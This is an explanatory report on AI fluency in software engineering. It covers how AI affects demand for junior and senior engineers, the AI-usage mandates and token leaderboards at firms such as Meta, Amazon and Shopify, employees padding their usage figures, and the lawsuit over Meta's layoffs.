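# AI fluency in software engineering: how employers assess it and how job requirements are changing

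## What AI fluency means and how AI could change demand for engineers

AI fluency is skill in using AI tools to do one's job well, including checking their output and knowing when not to use them. Since 2025, many technology firms have expected it of their software engineers. Some test for it in job interviews, and some have counted AI use in performance reviews. Over the same period, openings for beginners have shrunk relative to openings for experienced engineers, and economists disagree about how much of that change AI caused.

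A firm that wants every engineer to use AI may still want more engineers than before, fewer, or the same number with a different mix of experience. The outcome depends on what the tools can do, which engineers used to do that work, and how much more software people want once it gets cheaper.

### AI fluency and AI-building skills

Dakan and Feller (2025), who produced their framework with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, define AI fluency as interacting with AI in ways that are "effective, efficient, ethical and safe". They break it into four competencies. Delegation means setting goals and deciding whether, when and how to use AI. Description means explaining to the system what one wants. Discernment means judging accurately whether the output is good, and diligence means taking responsibility for the work. A fluent engineer might have an AI tool do the tedious conversion of some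 old test files, write the password-handling code by hand, read everything the tool produced before adding it to the product, and take responsibility if it fails.

People who are good at instructing an AI are not necessarily good at checking its work. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compares conversations in which Claude produced a finished item with conversations in which it did not. In the first group, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 13.4 points more likely to give examples, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context. The index covers only the conversation, and a programmer may well test the code afterwards, so the figures could overstate how often users skip these checks. Still, an employer who counts how often engineers use AI learns something about how they delegate work to it, but very little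 about how well they judge its output.

AI-building skills are those used to make AI systems. They include machine learning, in which a program learns from data instead of following hand-written rules, and PyTorch, a code library for building neural networks. An engineer can easily have these skills without being good at using AI tools, or the reverse. A web developer who has never trained a model may be excellent at steering an AI tool, and a machine-learning researcher may be careless about checking a tool's output.

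Statistics on "AI skills" often combine AI fluency, the ability to use and manage AI tools, with the technical skills for developing and governing AI systems. McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us* separates them and reports that demand for fluency grew nearly sevenfold in two years, while demand for the technical skills is growing more slowly. McKinsey's *AI fluency* puts demand for fluency at almost 14 times its level of three years earlier, but says the definition is already expanding to include building applications through plain-language prompts. If the definition widens between two counts, some of the measured growth comes from that change. These multiples also don't show how common the requirement is, since a rare requirement can grow fourteenfold and still be rare.

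*Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) reports that junior job adverts did not shift towards AI-specific skills, by which it means skills such as PyTorch. Because these skills are different from AI fluency, the finding does not show that employers are indifferent to whether beginners can use AI.

### From autocomplete to agents

In 2021 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, released a preview of Copilot, which suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. The technology behind it had been advancing for years, but Westby and colleagues argue that it became an economic shock only when a simple chat window made it easy to access. Even then, developers mostly used it for examples, direction and first attempts, and still judged for themselves whether the output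 was correct.

Coding agents came next. They plan a change, write the code, run it and correct it over many steps with little human input. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of young workers' employment, cites a rise in AI's score on software engineering benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. As of late 2026, agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled engineer a day or more. In August, Google (2026) described teams of agents that criticise one another's work and work for hours or days.

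AI now writes most of the new code at the leading AI companies. At Google, it wrote 25% of new code in October 2024 and 50% by the autumn of 2025. The share has since reached 75%, with human developers reviewing the result, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu cites an internal count from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, in which AI wrote 91.3% of code changes up to September 2026. Huxiu also says that Anthropic and OpenAI report between 80% and 90%.

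AI has not replaced human programmers. In the same DeepMind count, only 11.9% of merge requests, which are proposals to change the shared code, went through with almost no human help. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI over several rounds or rewrote core parts themselves. Despite all this AI-written code, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the laboratory's AI research and development, and that humans remain involved even where parts of the work are becoming automatic.

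The 88% figure measures how often people steer the AI, but not how many hours they spend doing so, which matters more for employment. DeepMind counted a change as fully autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction, so the 88% includes both changes that needed three one-line corrections and changes where an engineer spent a week rewriting a module.

### What junior and senior engineers do

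Beginners in software get small jobs such as fixing minor bugs, writing routine features to someone else's plan and tracking down errors. Westby and colleagues describe these tasks as narrower, more routine and easier to review than senior work, which centres on designing whole systems, reviewing code and coordination. Senior engineers spend much of their day in meetings, finding things out and helping colleagues rather than coding. Studies define "junior" differently. Westby and colleagues treat an advert as junior if it asks for three years' experience or less, while Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, use the word for students and recent graduates who have yet to start work.

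Firms have hired beginners partly because they did necessary routine work cheaply. Beginners also become the next senior engineers, and routine work helps train them. Suppose a shop's invoices show the wrong date. The repair is worth very little, but to make it a beginner has to find out which part of the program produces invoices, perhaps after a wrong guess or two, write a test and read a senior's comments on the result. Afterwards the beginner knows something about the whole system.

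Yu and Moon connect this to Lave and Wenger's (1991) theory of apprenticeship, in which newcomers learn by doing real work, starting with minor tasks where mistakes do little harm and gradually taking on more central ones. They also draw on the psychologist Manu Kapur's research on "productive failure", which found that learners who first struggled with an unfamiliar problem and failed came to understand it better than learners who were taught first. On this view, the wrong guesses about the invoice were useful because they led to better understanding.

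Yu and Moon interviewed 14 people in South Korea in March 2026: eight juniors and six engineers with at least six years in industry. They call the pattern they found "absorption": seniors now give AI the small tasks they would once have passed down. Because the sample was small and drawn from the researchers' own networks, the interviews can show how absorption happens but not how common it is. The juniors had also not yet held the jobs in question, so the seniors' accounts are better evidence about the workplace.

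### Substitution, complementarity and demand

Firms have a reason to use AI instead of beginners for routine tasks when AI costs less. Routine tasks take up more of a junior's week than a senior's, so Westby and colleagues expect this substitution to affect mainly juniors.

Westby and colleagues distinguish a worker's productivity from a firm's demand for workers. Several experiments have found that AI tools help less-experienced workers most. That could make each junior better value, but a firm may still need fewer of them. For example, a firm with fifty small bugs to fix each week needs ten juniors if each fixes five. If an AI tool lets each junior fix ten, the firm needs only five juniors.

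AI can also make workers more valuable, because the more code a firm can generate, the more it needs people to decide what to build, judge whether the code is right and fit the pieces together. Economists call two inputs complements when having more of one makes the other more useful, and human judgment currently seems to be a strong complement to AI code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that large gains in writing code shrank on the way to released software because human steps in the process slowed it down. The paper estimates an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that if AI effort becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, firms use only about 2.5% more of it per unit of human effort.

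The standard economic formula for two inputs with a fixed elasticity can illustrate how tight this limit is. If AI and people start with equal weight, an assumption made only for illustration, doubling the AI effort with the same people raises output by about 21%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise output only about 26% above its starting level, because people become the bottleneck. This benefits people who can do the judging. Better agents or lighter review would loosen the limit.

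AI's effect on the total hours of engineering work also depends on demand for software. Suppose a team produces 100 units of software a year, where a unit is a fixed amount of working program, and each unit takes ten hours of engineers' time, for a total of 1,000 hours. If AI cuts the time per unit by 40%, to six hours, and customers want no more software than before, the team needs only 600 hours. To keep all 1,000 hours busy, it has to sell 1,000 ÷ 6, or about 167 units, an increase of 67%. The increase must be more than 40% because the extra units also take only six hours each. In general, if hours per unit fall by a fraction s, output must grow by s/(1 − s) to keep total hours level. If hours per unit fall by 50%, output must double, and if they fall by 80%, output must reach five times its original level.

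Whether customers will buy that much depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that higher productivity can raise or lower employment, depending in part on this elasticity. If the price of software falls by the full 40%, the team's hours stay level at an elasticity of exactly 1, drop to about 775 at 0.5, and rise to about 1,667 at 2. The price will probably fall by less, since customers also pay for servers, sales staff and profit. If engineers' time makes up half of the price, the same saving lowers the price by only 20%, and the elasticity must be about 2.3 to keep hours level.

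Early signs on demand are mixed. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in the number of new apps across four major app marketplaces but no increase in total usage, so customers do not appear to be rushing to use more software. However, apps are an unusual case. They compete for people's free time, which does not grow when apps get cheaper, and many engineers write software that app stores don't sell, such as a bank's payment system or a hospital's booking software.

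Even if demand grows enough, beginners may not benefit. Suppose that juniors worked 400 of the original 1,000 hours and seniors 600, and that AI cuts junior hours per unit by 70% and senior hours per unit by 20%. Together, those cuts reduce total hours per unit by the same 40%.

| | Units of software | Junior hours | Senior hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
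| With AI, same output | 100 | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| With AI, output up 67% | 167 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

In the last row, total work has recovered, senior work is up by a third, and junior work has halved. Output would have to reach 333 units for junior work to return to 400 hours. The numbers are invented, but whenever AI saves more junior time than senior time, total work can hold up while the job market for beginners is bad. Westby and colleagues acknowledge that over a longer period cheap software may create new tasks and roles, and with them new ways into the occupation. The example leaves this out because it holds the division of labour fixed.

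### Codified and tacit knowledge

The argument so far has assumed that AI is better at junior work than at senior work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer a possible reason, based on the difference between codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge has been written down, and includes the grammar of a programming language, the standard algorithms and most of what a degree teaches. Tacit knowledge comes from experience and is seldom written down. For example, an engineer may know that the payments system slows down at the end of the month, or that a certain client describes every request as urgent.

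Language models learn from text, so they are strongest at codified knowledge, the kind that is written down. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge, so they compete directly with AI. Senior engineers can use AI for the codified part of their work and supply the tacit knowledge themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, citing Ide (2025) and Garicano and Rayo (2025), suggest that AI may be automating the checkable tasks that used to justify hiring beginners, while giving experienced staff more leverage. In their payroll data, young workers' employment declined in occupations that involve codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that involve tacit knowledge. They call this evidence only suggestive.

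An agent can attempt a checkable task, such as a bug fix, many times because a test shows whether each attempt worked. Huxiu makes a similar point about AI research, where closed problems can be scored automatically but a new architecture or a trade-off between values has no ready-made test. That would protect senior work unless someone finds a good way to score it.

Tacit knowledge can become codified, however. A team codifies it by writing down its habits and warnings for agents to read, and agents can read a firm's entire codebase and its records of past failures faster than any new recruit. If that continues, senior engineers' advantage may be temporary.

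### Who pays to train the next seniors

Firms may not keep hiring juniors, even though they need seniors and seniors start out as juniors, because the firm that pays for a junior's training may not be the one that benefits.

Suppose a beginner costs $120,000 a year, including the time seniors spend teaching, and does $120,000 worth of routine work. The firm breaks even and trains a future senior for free. Then AI makes routine work cheaper, and the beginner's output is worth only $80,000. The firm now loses $40,000 a year, or $120,000 over three years. It could recover that later by paying the trained engineer slightly less than their work is worth. But a rival that spent nothing on training can offer the full amount, so the first firm must match the offer or lose the engineer, and either way it doesn't recover the $120,000. Each firm therefore does best by hiring seniors trained elsewhere,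 but if all firms do so, there will be too few seniors to hire.

Several things soften this. Engineers do not change jobs for every small raise, and some of what they learn is useful only at the firm that taught them, so a firm can recover part of what it spends on training. Beginners could accept lower pay in return for training, although rent and student loans limit how low they can go. A shortage of senior engineers would also raise their pay, which would attract more people to the career but would not make any single firm more willing to train them.

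Westby and colleagues warn that firms' short-run savings may disrupt the long-run supply of experienced engineers. Yu and Moon think that individual effort cannot repair the pathway to senior roles, and that universities and employers will have to rebuild it deliberately. It is too early to see whether they are right. If a beginner takes six years to become a senior engineer, the minimum in Yu and Moon's sample, then someone whom nobody hired in 2023 will not be missing from the senior ranks until 2029. The largest uncertainty in the argument may be whether agents will take over a good part of senior work by then, in which case the industry may not need that person.

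### The slump and the ways of observing it

Technology firms hired heavily in 2021, when borrowing was cheap and the pandemic had moved much of daily life online. The slump that followed began before most firms were using much AI. Yu and Moon, drawing on an earlier version of the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, note that the market for beginners in AI-exposed jobs, meaning jobs with many tasks that AI could do or speed up, was already weakening in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Rising interest rates and earlier over-hiring are the usual explanations for that first drop. Since then, junior adverts have fallen relative to senior ones while AI tools have come into daily use. Because these two trends have overlapped for four years, they would look connected even if they were unrelated.

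Researchers have studied the question using several kinds of evidence, each of which measures something different. Company rules and interview formats show what firms officially demand, but not what managers enforce. Surveys record opinions and plans, and an employer can tell a pollster that AI skill is essential without acting on it. Experiments record actual choices, for example between two applicants who differ only in their AI skills, but usually in a setting simpler than a real hiring decision.

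Job adverts change early because, as Westby and colleagues point out, a firm can rewrite a requirement faster than it can reorganise a team. But adverts don't always lead to hires, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that AI itself may lead employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

Payroll records show who has a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a sample from the payroll company ADP that covers 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, enough to follow workers aged 22 to 25 in particular occupations. The sample overrepresents large firms, about 30% of its records lack a job title, and it shows workers' ages but not their years of experience. Government surveys represent the country better but include too few young workers in jobs exposed to AI to give precise answers. Headcount also reacts slowly, since a firm that stops hiring beginners will still have most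 of last year's beginners on its payroll. Payroll records don't show whether anyone at a firm uses AI, so researchers give each occupation an exposure score and compare jobs that AI could affect more with jobs it could affect less.

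## Company rules on how engineers must use AI

Memos, some published and many leaked, are the main evidence of what firms demand of their current engineers. According to these memos, firms told engineers in 2025 to use AI tools, and by early 2026 several were tracking how much each person used them. By autumn 2026, Meta had told its managers to stop judging engineers by these usage counts, and Amazon was telling its managers to treat them with care.

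### Shopify and Coinbase

In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told all staff in a memo that embracing AI was "a baseline expectation" (Osmonbekov, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, 2026). Teams that wanted more people first had to show why AI could not do the work, and Shopify would add questions about AI use to its performance reviews. Lütke did not specify how much AI use would be enough.

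In 2025 Shopify built a leaderboard of the employees who used the most AI, measured in tokens. Tokens are the units in which AI companies count and bill usage, and each is about the length of a short word or part of one. In *The Pulse*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely calls it the first token leaderboard he knows of. Farhan Thawar, Shopify's head of engineering, told Gergely that the company celebrated heavy users if they were doing great work with AI, and that he wanted to know why someone at the top had spent, say, $1,000 a month.

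Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, took a harder line. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said on a podcast in August 2025 that he had given engineers a few days to start using AI coding tools, called a Saturday meeting for those who hadn't, and fired the ones without a good reason. There is little doubt that the dismissals happened, since Armstrong described them himself, but he didn't say how many there were. Engineers could meet the requirement he described just by setting up the tool, even if they weren't good at using it.

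### Meta's rule and its withdrawal

Meta went furthest in tying AI use to careers. In a November 2025 memo, its head of human resources, Janelle Gale, made "AI-driven impact" a core expectation for 2026 (Munis, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, 2026). The rule applied to marketing and operations staff as well as engineers. People Matters, a human resources publication, reported that employees would have to show how AI had improved their efficiency, creativity or problem-solving, and that the results would influence promotions and raises. AI use would not formally affect reviews until 2026, but Meta encouraged staff to start including examples immediately. The memo also announced an "AI Performance Assistant" to help staff write their reviews (HR Grapevine, 2025).

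Meta tied AI use to performance reviews because many of its engineers were not using the tools consistently, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews*. Meta also offered training, ran an internal game called "Level Up" in which employees earned badges for AI milestones, and set up dashboards that showed adoption by team.

In January 2026 Meta introduced Checkpoint, a review system that grades output rather than effort and under which the best performers could earn bonuses of 200% or more (Angelo, *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort*, 2026). But around the same time Meta began requiring engineers to use AI in their work, and its performance system tracked hundreds of measures, including token use and AI-assisted coding, according to 龙's *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, a Chinese report that draws on the technology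 news site The Information. Some employees concluded that high token use led to good ratings, and used more tokens as a result.

The most visible result was a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude. An employee built it on Meta's internal network from company data covering more than 85,000 people. It listed the top 250 users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". Employees used more than 60 trillion tokens over 30 days, and Munis puts the top user's total at 281 billion. That is about 400 times the average employee's use, or roughly 108,000 tokens a second averaged over the 30 days. Nobody can read or write that fast, so nearly all of it must have come from agents running in parallel.

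Estimates of Meta's bill for the month differ. At $5 per million tokens, the price Munis uses, the top user's tokens would have cost $1.4 million and the whole company's about $300 million. Gergely estimates the company's total at $900 million at list prices, which implies about $15 per million tokens, but thinks Meta probably paid more than $100 million after discounts. Engineers he spoke to said that people at the top of the board were producing throwaway work that month.

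The leaderboard, Claudeonomics, came down in April 2026, two days after The Information wrote about it. Meta told Munis that the employee had decided to take it down and that the company had not asked for this. Meta continued to count software engineers' token use on a separate, official dashboard.

Meta's leaders were giving mixed signals at the time. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. His advice was "Keep doing it. No limit." According to 龙, Bosworth warned in an internal memo that same April that nobody should use AI tools just for the sake of it, and that token use was not in itself a measure of impact. The two statements are compatible, since heavy spending can be productive or wasteful, but an employee worried about the next review could easily remember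 only the first.

Cost and supply were probably factors for Meta too. WIRED reported that the company moved to ration AI use a couple of months after the leaderboard closed. Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* cites a June Financial Times report that Google was limiting the tokens it supplied to Meta.

On 1 September 2026, Meta executives Maher Saba and Santosh Janardhan told engineers in new guidance that the company "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate ...". Managers are instead to consider the quality of an engineer's output, the speed of the work, and the complexity and scope of the problems taken on. The guidance no longer mentions specific AI tools. WIRED found that Meta also replaced criteria such as "usage of AI" and the "AI Native" designation in its company-wide review guidance with looser wording, under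 which good outcomes "can be supported by AI or other means".

Meta employees received three labels, "AI Native", "AI First" and "AI Enabled". According to a lawsuit that some of them filed in July, the labels tracked how much a person used AI. Meta's spokesperson Tracy Clayton told WIRED that the company had never used the labels for performance evaluation and had always judged people on their contributions. That is hard to reconcile with WIRED's description of the documents, because if the new guidance removed "AI Native" as a criterion, the old guidance must have included it. Clayton's statement could still be true if managers had the wording but didn't apply it, and Meta could track token use in its performance system without rating anyone by it. No public record shows what managers did with the token data.

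By September, however, the count would have done little to distinguish one engineer from another anyway, because, according to the same memo, agents had assisted with 93% of code changes at Meta. Some employees told WIRED that the change relieved them of pressure to use AI where it made no sense. Others believed that management still wanted proof that they could use it well. Meta was also encouraging staff to test Hatch, its own agent, which uses more tokens than a chatbot does.

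### Tokenmaxxing at Microsoft and Salesforce

Tokenmaxxing means using AI needlessly in order to raise one's measured usage. The most detailed descriptions come from engineers who spoke to Gergely in the spring of 2026. One was a fairly new employee at Microsoft, which has had an internal token leaderboard since January 2026 and also tracks how much code AI writes. This engineer had no interest in reaching the top of the board and only wanted to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI". The methods were simple:

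- asking the AI questions that the documentation already answers, which is ten times slower
- having it prototype a feature that nobody will build, then throwing the prototype away
- sending every task to the agent, including ones that would be much faster by hand, and watching it fail

The last habit is close to the opposite of AI fluency, but it looks like enthusiasm in a usage count. Microsoft's leaderboard also had some of the company's most senior engineers, a group that had generally written little code, in the top five, and vice-presidents who spend most of the day in meetings in the top twenty. They may have found very good uses for agents, or simply had more freedom to experiment.

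Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, expected its engineers to spend a minimum amount on AI tools each month. An engineer there told Gergely that a small program on each person's computer showed their spending next to the minimum and updated every 15 minutes. At the time, the minimum was $100 on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and $70 on Cursor, an AI code editor. The monthly limits were $250 and $170, but engineers could exceed them by pressing a button, and some departments had removed them. Anyone could look up a colleague's spending, and many engineers did so to work out what was slightly above average, then spent that much.

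If every engineer tries to spend more than the average on AI, the average rises. If it starts at $200 a month and each engineer spends 5% more than the previous month's average, it reaches about $359 after a year, even if nobody's work has changed.

From outside, Google's approach looks more like encouragement. Business Insider reported in mid-2025 that a Google engineering vice-president had told the company's software engineers to use AI in their coding. Google publicises the share of its new code that AI writes, but that figure covers the whole company, not individual engineers.

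The Microsoft and Salesforce accounts come from very few people, and both describe the spring of 2026. Meta rewrote its rules within months, so the other firms may have changed theirs too. The cases that reach the press involve large American technology companies, usually ones where someone with a complaint talked to a reporter, so they cannot show how many employers have rules like these.

### Why a usage count stops measuring skill

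A token count is somewhat informative until people are rewarded for it. An engineer with a count near zero in mid-2025 had probably not tried the tools, and a manager could usefully ask why. Gergely thinks Shopify's leaderboard worked in its early days for this reason. The tools were weaker then, most engineers were still experimenting, and the leaderboard encouraged them to use AI.

Even then, the count measured use, not skill. An engineer who explains a problem badly may use a few million tokens on repeated attempts, when a precise explanation could have produced a good answer with a few thousand.

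Rewards make matters worse because padding is so cheap. Think of each engineer's count as useful tokens plus padding. With no reward there is no padding, and ranking people by their count is the same as ranking them by useful AI use. Now suppose that people pad by different amounts, unrelated to how much useful work they do with AI. The correlation between the count and useful use is then

σ_u / √(σ_u² + σ_p²)

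where σ_u is the spread (the standard deviation) of useful use across engineers and σ_p is the spread of padding. If the two spreads are equal, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.71. If padding varies three times as much as useful use, the correlation is 0.32, and the ranking is mostly noise. This is probably too kind to the count. The people with the strongest reason to pad are those who would otherwise be at the bottom, and if they pad enough, the order can reverse.

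A minimum such as Salesforce's does a different kind of harm. Everyone who would have fallen below it does just enough to meet it, so managers can no longer use the count to find the people who need help, the only group it was useful for finding.

Gergely compares token counts to lines of code, which firms used to measure programmers' productivity until it became clear that anyone could inflate the number with repetitive or throwaway code. The best programmers also often solve a problem with less code. Tokens are even easier to inflate, because an agent can keep using them while the engineer is away.

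A long-serving Meta engineer gave Gergely a more cynical explanation. The engineer suspected that Meta wanted the usage itself, because records of real engineers working with agents are useful for training its next coding model. Meta has not said so, but this would explain why a firm might tolerate a measure that everybody knew was bad.

### Amazon's compromise

Amazon had its own leaderboard, Kirorank, which scored staff on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. Some employees climbed it by giving agents pointless tasks. Osmonbekov reports that Amazon withdrew the leaderboard in May 2026, while *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) dates the episode to June. Amazon said the leaderboard was a trial version and had never been a formal or approved tool. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff, "Please don't use AI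 just for the sake of using AI".

In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026), a senior engineer, introduces a memo that Amazon published to its engineers and their managers on 27 October. The memo accompanied a new guideline on what Amazon expects of a software engineer. The senior engineers who wrote the guideline had debated how much of it should be about AI. They expected any definition of good AI practice to look out of date within a year, so they wrote the guideline around what they thought would not change, which is an engineer's effect on customers, the business and the team. They still urged everyone to start using AI as soon as possible, and were certain that it would be central to software engineering.

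The memo favors judging people by long-term outcomes, but concedes that these arrive late, are difficult to measure and are hard to separate from other factors. Some parts of Amazon had therefore used token counts, adoption of AI tools, or the number of code changes and reviews. The memo calls these metrics "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters, and warns that turning them into targets would raise costs and make software more complicated.

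It then defends using them, with care and judgement, arguing that they correlate well with the outputs that matter. It explains that the teams that have embraced AI most, which Amazon calls "frontier teams", are delivering more, and that teams that have not are falling behind.

That correlation may arise because good teams adopt new tools earlier and would have been ahead without them. Testing whether AI use raises output requires experiments. Some of the output measures are also suspect. The memo lists counts of code changes among the flawed metrics, and a team that uses agents heavily will tend to produce more code changes whether or not customers benefit. Finally, the correlation comes from a period when few people were gaming the numbers, and it may not last once managers act on them, as Amazon had just learned from Kirorank.

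Amazon advised managers to find out why engineers at the 10th percentile of AI use aren't getting value from the tools, and to check whether output at the 90th percentile is rising in line with usage. This is a better use of a flawed measure than ranking engineers by it, because it leads managers to investigate. Amazon asks engineers whose work doesn't benefit from current tools to document why and tell their manager. Its memo calls this "a finding, not a failing", and the company treats being able to explain it as a sign of good judgement. Of all the company rules, this comes closest to rewarding people for knowing when not to use AI.

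The weakness is that someone will always be near the 10th percentile, however much the team uses AI. That person may worry that their manager will read the memo less generously than Amazon's senior engineers intended. Tilo points out that it is unclear from the memo whether the metrics count in formal reviews or promotion decisions. Amazon also aims for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week.

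The Financial Times reported in March that, after a run of outages, Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed the newspaper's account of AI's part in the outages. A sign-off rule uses seniority as a stand-in for the ability to check AI's output, which is crude but harder to game than a token count. It also adds to senior engineers' work. If agents let a junior engineer produce three times as many changes, a senior engineer has to review three times as many, and human review is already one of the stages where the gains from writing code faster are lost.

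### What firms reward instead

Shopify still counts AI usage but has changed how it uses the count. Thawar told Gergely that the company had renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to stop people competing. If someone's spending jumps within a day, the system automatically cuts off their access until they confirm that the spending was intentional. This has caught agents running out of control and uncovered faults in Shopify's systems. Thawar also talks to the biggest spenders about what they are doing. He has found cost per token more revealing than total usage, because the engineers with expensive tokens turned out to be doing interesting, in-depth work.

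According to Osmonbekov, Lütke complained in September 2026 that workers were producing "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review. Counts of AI usage include the usage that produced this work, but not the extra time colleagues spend reviewing it.

Amazon now uses a measure called normalised deployments, which Tilo describes as tracking engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, instead of counting tokens. This reflects engineers' work better than token counts do, since running an agent overnight for no purpose would not count. However, the measure depends heavily on who decides which code is useful, and engineers may be tempted to split one change into several whenever they are measured on finished changes.

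At Mimecast, a cybersecurity company, managers now consider AI in performance reviews but give no credit for usage or time saved. Stoller (2026), in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, reports that about half of Mimecast's employees have set themselves goals such as earning an AI fluency certificate or learning to build a team of agents. Bonuses depend partly on company-wide results. Tim Seamans, the vice-president in charge of AI, said that employees were not required to use AI to achieve those results, but that the results would be almost unachievable without it.

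Mimecast still monitors usage. AI agents send managers regular reports on each employee's AI use and token efficiency, and people who don't adopt what Seamans calls an "AI-native mindset" would tend to be rated below expectations. Employees who know about the reports have much the same incentive as the engineer at Microsoft, though the efficiency figure may discourage the crudest padding of AI use.

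Other firms have retreated. SHRM's *Should AI Usage Be Standalone Employee Performance Metric* cites Duolingo, the language-learning company, which backtracked on a 2025 decision to consider employees' AI use in their reviews. Executives are still divided. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that produce AI tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens a year.

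In most of these cases, a manager's judgement of quality, difficulty and results replaces the count. Managers made those judgements before AI, with the usual problems of favouritism and uneven standards, and firms turned to counting partly because judging is slow. None of the companies has published a comparison of engineers' work before and after it changed its rule, so the rules alone don't show whether either approach improved the work.

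### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

Meta announced in April 2026 that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, starting on 20 May. On 13 July, 26 of the people it had selected sued anonymously in federal court in California, raising the question of whether usage data had affected people's careers. The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers* (2026) called the suit apparently the first to challenge a major American technology company's use of AI in layoffs.

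The plaintiffs allege that Meta scored and ranked employees using internal systems that included dashboards of token use, data on keystrokes and other activity, AI-assisted performance rankings and Metamate, Meta's AI assistant. All 26 plaintiffs had taken, requested or been approved for legally protected leave, such as medical or parental leave, in the previous two years. Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*, report that about half had taken leave for pregnancy or caregiving. Employees on leave can't accumulate tokens or keystrokes, and the plaintiffs say that Meta neither paused the scoring nor corrected for their absence.

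Yearly token totals make engineers who take leave look less active. If two equally good engineers each use 100 million tokens per month of work, one who works all year reaches 1,200 million, while one who takes four months of parental leave reaches 800 million, a third less. Dividing by months worked removes that gap. But if colleagues double their monthly use during those four months, as could easily happen in 2026, the returning engineer will look half as active as everyone else until catching up.

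The plaintiffs rely on several laws, including the Family and Medical Leave Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. They also claim "disparate impact". Under this principle, a rule that looks neutral can be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group and the job doesn't require it. Women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave, so the plaintiffs argue that a score that treats absence as low performance disadvantages women. The Trump administration has told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, but workers can still bring them.

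The number of plaintiffs doesn't show whether the layoff had a disparate impact. Meta had roughly 80,000 employees. If 5% of them had taken protected leave, a layoff that ignored leave entirely would still have included about 400 such people. To show a disproportion, the plaintiffs would need to compare the rate of leave among everyone Meta selected with the rate among everyone it kept, and Meta holds those records. An individual who claims that a manager counted leave against them doesn't need these statistics.

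Meta denies the claims and says people, not AI, made the decisions. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, summarises a sworn declaration by Linh Doan, a human resources director. Doan says business leaders chose whom to lay off using documented criteria: job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. Doan also says leave and disability played no part.

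Past performance ratings may be the most important item on that list. If the ratings reflected usage data, leaders could have made every choice themselves and still have relied on that data. The timing helps Meta, because AI use was not supposed to affect reviews formally until 2026, so ratings from 2025 or earlier should not include it. But Meta had encouraged people to mention their AI work before the rule took effect, and that may well have influenced managers' ratings. Settling this would take the ratings and the notes behind them.

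On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused to stop the layoffs. He found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions going to the merits", a lower standard than showing they were likely to win, and the two sides' sworn accounts conflicted sharply. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* explains that an emergency order also requires harm that money cannot repair later. Orrick thought damages or back pay could make up for lost health insurance, leave and shares. But four plaintiffs held work visas that Meta sponsored, and would have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. He considered that harm probably irreparable, left open the possibility of an order to protect the four, and told Meta to explain how and why it had selected them.

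The ruling did not decide whether token counts influenced anyone's dismissal. Carrier Management (2026) reported that this question goes to private arbitration, where the evidence and the outcome may never become public. WIRED described the case as ongoing in September, when Meta told its engineers it would not evaluate them by token counts.

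## How coding interviews test or forbid AI use

Employers can count the tokens their own engineers use, but they have no such record for applicants, so they have to rely on interviews. AI tools have undermined the coding interview that large technology firms had used for about 15 years. Firms have responded by banning AI, returning to in-person interviews, changing the questions, or giving candidates an AI assistant to use. Many combine several of these.

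### The puzzle interview

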